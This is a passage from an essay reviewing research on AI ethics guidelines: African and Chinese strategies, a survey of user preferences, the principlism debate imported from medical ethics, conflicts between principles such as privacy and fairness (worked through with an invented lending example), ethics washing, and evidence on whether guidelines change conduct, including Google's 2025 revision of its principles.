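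The additions are more distinctive. Okolo and Raji write that the African Union's 2024 strategy lists four kinds of risk. Its "system-level" risks, such as bias and poor data protection, are familiar from the 2019 study. The other three are environmental damage, structural problems such as unemployment and unequal access to AI, and threats to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. Okolo and Raji also credit the strategy with recognising Ubuntu, an ethic in which people become full persons through their relations with others.

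Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, is more doubtful about Ubuntu's role. He examined five national strategies published in English, along with several continental initiatives, and found that they rarely refer to Ubuntu, even implicitly. Of the national strategies, only Benin's did, indirectly and without explaining how Ubuntu would apply to AI. He concluded that a distinct African AI ethics had yet to be defined. The two accounts are compatible, since a strategy can mention Ubuntu without specifying what it requires.

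A shared list of principles does not show that each country reached it independently. Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024) observed in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* that many African governance efforts were taking shape without consideration of whether they suited local conditions. Some of the similarity probably comes from governments borrowing international templates.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied priorities instead of principles. They rated AI strategies from 13 African countries and the African Union, and all 14 strongly emphasised economic development. Attention to ethics, safety and risk ranged from high in Nigeria and Morocco to low in six countries, including Egypt and Senegal. They also rated 35 speeches, press releases and public statements. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety but its public statements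 scored low, and scores for Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda were also lower in public statements. These ratings are two researchers' judgements of a small collection, but they suggest that a government may give a subject more weight in a strategy than elsewhere.

A keyword count would miss any differences in what the same words mean in Chinese and other guidelines. In June 2019, two months after Jobin's team stopped collecting documents, a Chinese government expert committee issued a set of principles. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found them in line with international ones, apart from their stress on "human-machine harmony". But Fung and Etienne (2022), in *Confucius, cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared them with the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group and concluded that an "apparent likeness" in the concepts concealed differences. The World Economic Forum's *Can China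 and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) makes the same comparison and looks for the causes of the differences in each side's philosophical traditions.

### What users prefer

Guidelines record what organisations chose to publish, which may not be what the public wants. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia about the eleven principles from the 2019 study. Each participant imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and chose eleven times between two systems, each described by four of the principles. The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight for each principle, with solidarity fixed at zero as the baseline.

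Privacy had the largest weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176), transparency (0.155), trust (0.150), non-maleficence (0.144) and responsibility (0.124). Dignity, beneficence and autonomy had much lower weights, and sustainability was statistically no different from solidarity. All five common principles are among the users' top six. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.7, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The main differences are that privacy rises from fifth to first and trust from eighth to fourth.

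These preferences were mild. Under the researchers' model, about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity. The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of choices. The largest, 47% of the sample, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and his co-authors called this group "ethically disengaged" and suggested that its members might be relying on institutions to oversee AI.

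Preferences also varied by country and setting. The weight for privacy was 0.076 in China and 0.372 in Australia, and non-maleficence varied even more, from 0.039 to 0.361. This fits poorly with the 2020 report, in which privacy was one of the principles that varied least between regions. The two studies covered different countries, but a principle can evidently appear in documents everywhere while people value it quite differently. Participants considering a loan put justice and fairness first, and those considering medical care gave extra weight to non-maleficence.

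The experiment is a limited test of the guidelines. Its participants came from paid online panels, none of them in Africa or South America, and their hypothetical choices may not match what they would do in practice. They could choose only among the eleven principles offered, so the study could not identify concerns missing from the guidelines. The researchers also had to choose one definition for principles that the guidelines define differently. They described transparency as including public source code, and non-maleficence as avoiding even unintentional harm.

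### What a mention does show

Defenders of the count can reply that a mention is still informative. Most issuers were free to leave out any subject they liked, yet most of them wrote about transparency and fairness. This suggests they felt they had to, whether out of conviction or because readers expected it. Of the twelve companies in Rudschies and colleagues' sample, nine mentioned fairness and eleven mentioned transparency. No plausible change to the threshold, categories or sample would remove either principle from the list.

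Jobin, Ienca and Vayena also claimed less than some later summaries of their work suggest. Ienca told Science|Business that the study was "not a conclusion" and that many people were too eager to decide what the principles of AI should be.

The counts may be most reliable where they are low. A document needed only one passage about energy use or the environment to count towards sustainability, and 70 of the 84 had none. High counts are harder to interpret, because issuers who disagree about who should answer for an AI system's mistakes all count equally towards responsibility.

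## The dispute over whether shared principles guide conduct

Even if every issuer of guidelines meant the same thing by "fairness", engineers and managers might still build the same systems they would have built without the guidelines. Philosophers of medicine have argued since 1990 over whether a short list of principles can guide decisions, and writers on AI guidelines have borrowed heavily from that dispute.

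### Principlism in medicine

Principlism is an approach to practical ethics in which people reason from a few general principles. Its main source is *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook that the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. Their four principles are respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, each principle is binding but not absolute, and none ranks above the others in advance.

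Applying the principles therefore takes two further steps, specification and balancing. Specification means adding content to a principle until it becomes a rule for a type of case, so that "respect autonomy" might become "do not operate on a competent adult without consent". Balancing means deciding which principle weighs more when two still conflict, for instance when a patient refuses a transfusion that would save her life.

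Only two of the four medical principles, non-maleficence and justice, are among the five on which Jobin and colleagues found convergence. The other three, transparency, responsibility and privacy, are not separate principles in the medical list.

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" in 1990 as a criticism. Annoni (2026) sets out their case in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*. A principle such as Mill's principle of utility sums up a theory, so anyone unsure how to apply it can go back to the theory. Beauchamp and Childress drew on several incompatible theories, and nothing ties their four principles together. Clouser and Gert concluded that the principles are only headings for things to think about, which "provide a guide only when no guide is needed". On this view, specification, or making the principles more specific,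 doesn't solve the problem, because two doctors can specify the same principle in opposite ways and the method offers no impartial way to choose between them.

They also complained that the list mixes rules with ideals. People can always obey a rule such as "do not deceive", but they cannot help everyone, so morality encourages general helpfulness without requiring it. Many AI guidelines also mix the two, listing a ban on discrimination alongside a hope that AI will benefit humanity.

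Beauchamp and Childress concede much of this. In the eighth edition of their book, they say that they never offered a general moral theory and that the principles need interpretation before they can guide anyone. Beauchamp has written elsewhere that leaving room for judgement "is no imperfection in principles", because people must take responsibility for how they apply them. On ideals, they reply that morality does require some help for others, and that doctors have further duties to help because of their role.

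Annoni finds the reply about doctors' duties persuasive but thinks the problem of impartiality remains. He cites the World Medical Association's code of ethics, which the medical profession largely drafted and approved for itself. An AI company that decides what its own fairness principle requires is in much the same position, usually with less outside scrutiny.

### Four things medicine has and AI development lacks

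Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks principlism influenced medicine because of the institutions around it. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he wrote that AI development, compared with medicine, lacks common aims and fiduciary duties, professional history and norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. He overstated how closely the principles in AI guidelines resemble the four principles of medical ethics, but his argument would apply to any list of principles.

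First, doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have fiduciary duties, which require them to put the patient's interests ahead of their own. A company that sells software for sentencing or insurance serves its customers, and the people the software assesses are not party to the sale. This is still largely true in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, a legal form whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But under the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so the legal form has created no duty to users.

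Medicine also has a long professional history, and specific scandals shaped its norms. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt found nothing comparable in AI, whose developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their decisions affect. The gap looks narrower if one considers the field where a system is used. In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2025) argues that AI ethics has put too much effort into inventing norms rather than keeping existing ones. Mental health care already has rules on confidentiality and careful diagnosis, and the maker of a therapy chatbot could start from those. This is harder for the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for therapy, homework and tax returns.

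Methods for putting principles into practice have changed more. In 2019 there were several techniques for building values into design, but researchers had tried them mainly in universities. By July 2025 an OECD catalogue listed 938 tools for trustworthy AI, including 24 trust marks, which certify that a system meets certain criteria. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) sorted the tools by purpose. Transparency had the most tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and the environment had few, and training materials were the rarest type of tool. Most of the trust marks focus on testing and monitoring a finished system, when a flaw in the data may be expensive to fix.

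These counts show only which tools are available. Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels and did not examine whether anyone uses the tools or whether they work, whereas Mittelstadt had asked for proven methods. An earlier count has a similar weakness. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* lists 121 "implementations" of AI principles, including 28 pieces of software, 20 laws or regulations and ten training courses. Another 26 are themselves guidelines.

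Accountability is the remaining gap. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patient can sue. A programmer expelled by a professional society can usually keep working, because most countries still don't require programmers to have a licence. But companies face more laws than they did in 2019. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and is phasing in duties for makers of high-risk systems. A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software, so people injured by a defective system can claim compensation without proving negligence.

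Mittelstadt wrote that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The AI Act is a broad framework, but it creates no such duties.

### When principles conflict

The principles themselves pose a difficulty that better institutions would not remove. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) cites the House of Lords report on AI, one of the 84 documents. The report called it unacceptable to deploy a system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Taken literally, this rule would deny patients a program that diagnoses disease more accurately than doctors but can't fully explain its decisions, even if every patient wanted it.

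Whittlestone and colleagues call such conflicts tensions and recommend studying them directly. Some are strict trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of another. Society then has to choose, and they want the public involved. Other tensions come from the limits of present technology or institutions, so research might remove them. Telling the two apart requires a concrete case. One of their examples is a project by Google DeepMind and the Royal Free, a London hospital, to detect acute kidney injury early using patients' records. Better diagnosis conflicted with privacy, and Britain's data protection regulator set the limit, ruling in 2017 that the hospital had broken the law in how it shared the data.

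Jobin's example of a contradictory guideline, one that wants larger datasets to prevent discrimination and also promises people control over their data, can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose a bank tests a lending model on 10,000 past borrowers who repaid their loans, 200 of them from a minority. The model would have wrongly rejected 20% of the minority borrowers and 15% of the others. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

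1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error for the minority is 5.5 percentage points, so the five-point gap could be chance. If half of the 200 minority borrowers use their right to withdraw their data, the margin grows to 7.8 points. To reduce it to two points, the bank would need about 1,540 minority borrowers, over 1,300 more than it has. It must also record who belongs to the minority, which some borrowers would rather not disclose. The people the check is meant to protect would therefore give up the most privacy.

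Technology can only partly ease the tension. The bank could publish its error counts with differential privacy, a method recommended by some guidelines that adds noise to data. At a strict setting (a privacy parameter of 0.1, where lower means more private), a standard version typically shifts a count by about 14 people. That is negligible among 9,800 borrowers but moves the minority's error rate by seven points, enough to hide the gap. A setting of 1 reduces the shift to 0.7 points but protects each borrower less. Volunteers could supply extra data for the test alone, although they may differ from everyone else. Someone still has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much certainty about bias.

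The EU's legislators made one such decision in Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024. It lets makers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The listed conditions do not include the person's consent. Within these narrow limits, the article puts fairness ahead of individual control, which no one could have inferred from a guideline that endorses both values.

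Guidance for a particular field can be more specific than a general list of principles, but writing it still involves value choices. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) examined guidance from the American and Australian defence establishments. One American unit uses a worksheet to check whether a team has clearly defined its tasks, but gives no criteria for a good definition. The paper identifies five choices that writers of such guidance must make: which model of a system's life cycle to use, whom to consult, what accountability is for, what to audit and how to make decisions traceable. An audit that uses only numerical measures, for example, will probably produce superficial compliance. Blanchard and colleagues want each organisation to make these choices with the people affected and to state how principles rank in a given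 case. This would make the process of specifying principles more open, though the organisation would still make the final decision about its own duties.

### Uselessness, ethics washing and a defence

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further than Mittelstadt or Whittlestone's group. He calls the principles meaningless because people contest them or cannot apply them, isolated because the AI industry and its engineers' education largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences.

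A related charge is ethics washing, which means publishing ethical commitments to improve one's image or avoid regulation without changing conduct. *Ethics as attention to context* reports an argument by Resseguier and Rodrigues that AI guidelines encourage this by treating ethics as a softer kind of law. Companies that want to avoid firm limits then have reason to prefer principles. Mittelstadt adds that a company can gain trust immediately by signing a vague code, without giving anything up. The charge can be hard to prove, because a company that tried to change and failed can look the same from outside as one that never tried.

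The faults Munn identifies may also belong to particular guidelines rather than to guidelines in general. Whittlestone and colleagues mention industry pledges not to develop technology for autonomous weapons, which are specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach. Guideline writers can define their terms and attach penalties, and some have begun to respond to criticisms like Munn's.

Another defence is that critics judge principles only as a starting point for writing rules, where progress is slow and every step controversial, and overlook their influence on professional culture. "Do no harm" is too obvious and too vague to instruct a doctor, yet medical schools repeat it, and a doctor who openly disregarded it would lose the respect of colleagues. Respect for patient autonomy helped displace the older attitude that the doctor knows best. A doctor who believes in it will check that a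 patient has understood the risks, while one who does not may only ask for a signature. Developers who habitually think about speed and scale might likewise consider different designs if their colleagues kept asking about fairness.

Defenders of this kind still want binding rules. They argue that rules work better with a supportive culture, because no rulebook covers every decision and people cut corners on requirements they think pointless. Their view also implies that it hardly matters whether the guidelines share five principles or seven, or exactly how the principles are worded, as long as people keep discussing them.

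Medicine is an awkward model for this argument, however, because its culture changed while courts, licensing boards and ethics committees were also putting pressure on doctors. That makes it difficult to say how much the principles contributed. Whether principles can change developers' culture without that pressure is an empirical question.

### Evidence on conduct

The best-known experiment, from 2018, predates most of the guidelines. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions, and told only some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery. Blanchard and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the answers of those participants and the rest. With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small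 effect, and it measured survey answers, not behaviour at work. It also did not test the cultural defence, which is about years of repetition among colleagues.

Research on other workplaces bears more directly on that defence. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) of studies of unethical decisions at work. He reports that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect, and that codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. This supports the critics' view of published principles, but it also partly supports the defenders, since a code can apparently do some good inside an organisation that takes it seriously.

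For AI companies, the most systematic measurements concern transparency, the principle that guidelines mention most. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of large AI models out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. In 2025, IBM, which issued two of the 84 guidelines, scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. After years of near-universal support for transparency, the typical developer still withholds more than half of the information on the index's list, although the index cannot establish what any company would have disclosed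 without a guideline.

Google's principles, also among the 84 documents, contained a commitment that later changed. The company published them in June 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google had already decided not to renew the drone contract, so the principles did not cause that decision. But in October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications.

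In February 2025 Google replaced the document and dropped the list of excluded applications. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on technology that supports national security. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

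The revision would hardly change a count like the one in the 2019 study, because the new text still mentions unfair bias, privacy and security. Google removed the most specific part, the kind of pledge that Whittlestone and colleagues had singled out as able to guide action. The pledge was definite enough to rule out some contracts, but it was voluntary, so Google could delete it without anyone's permission.
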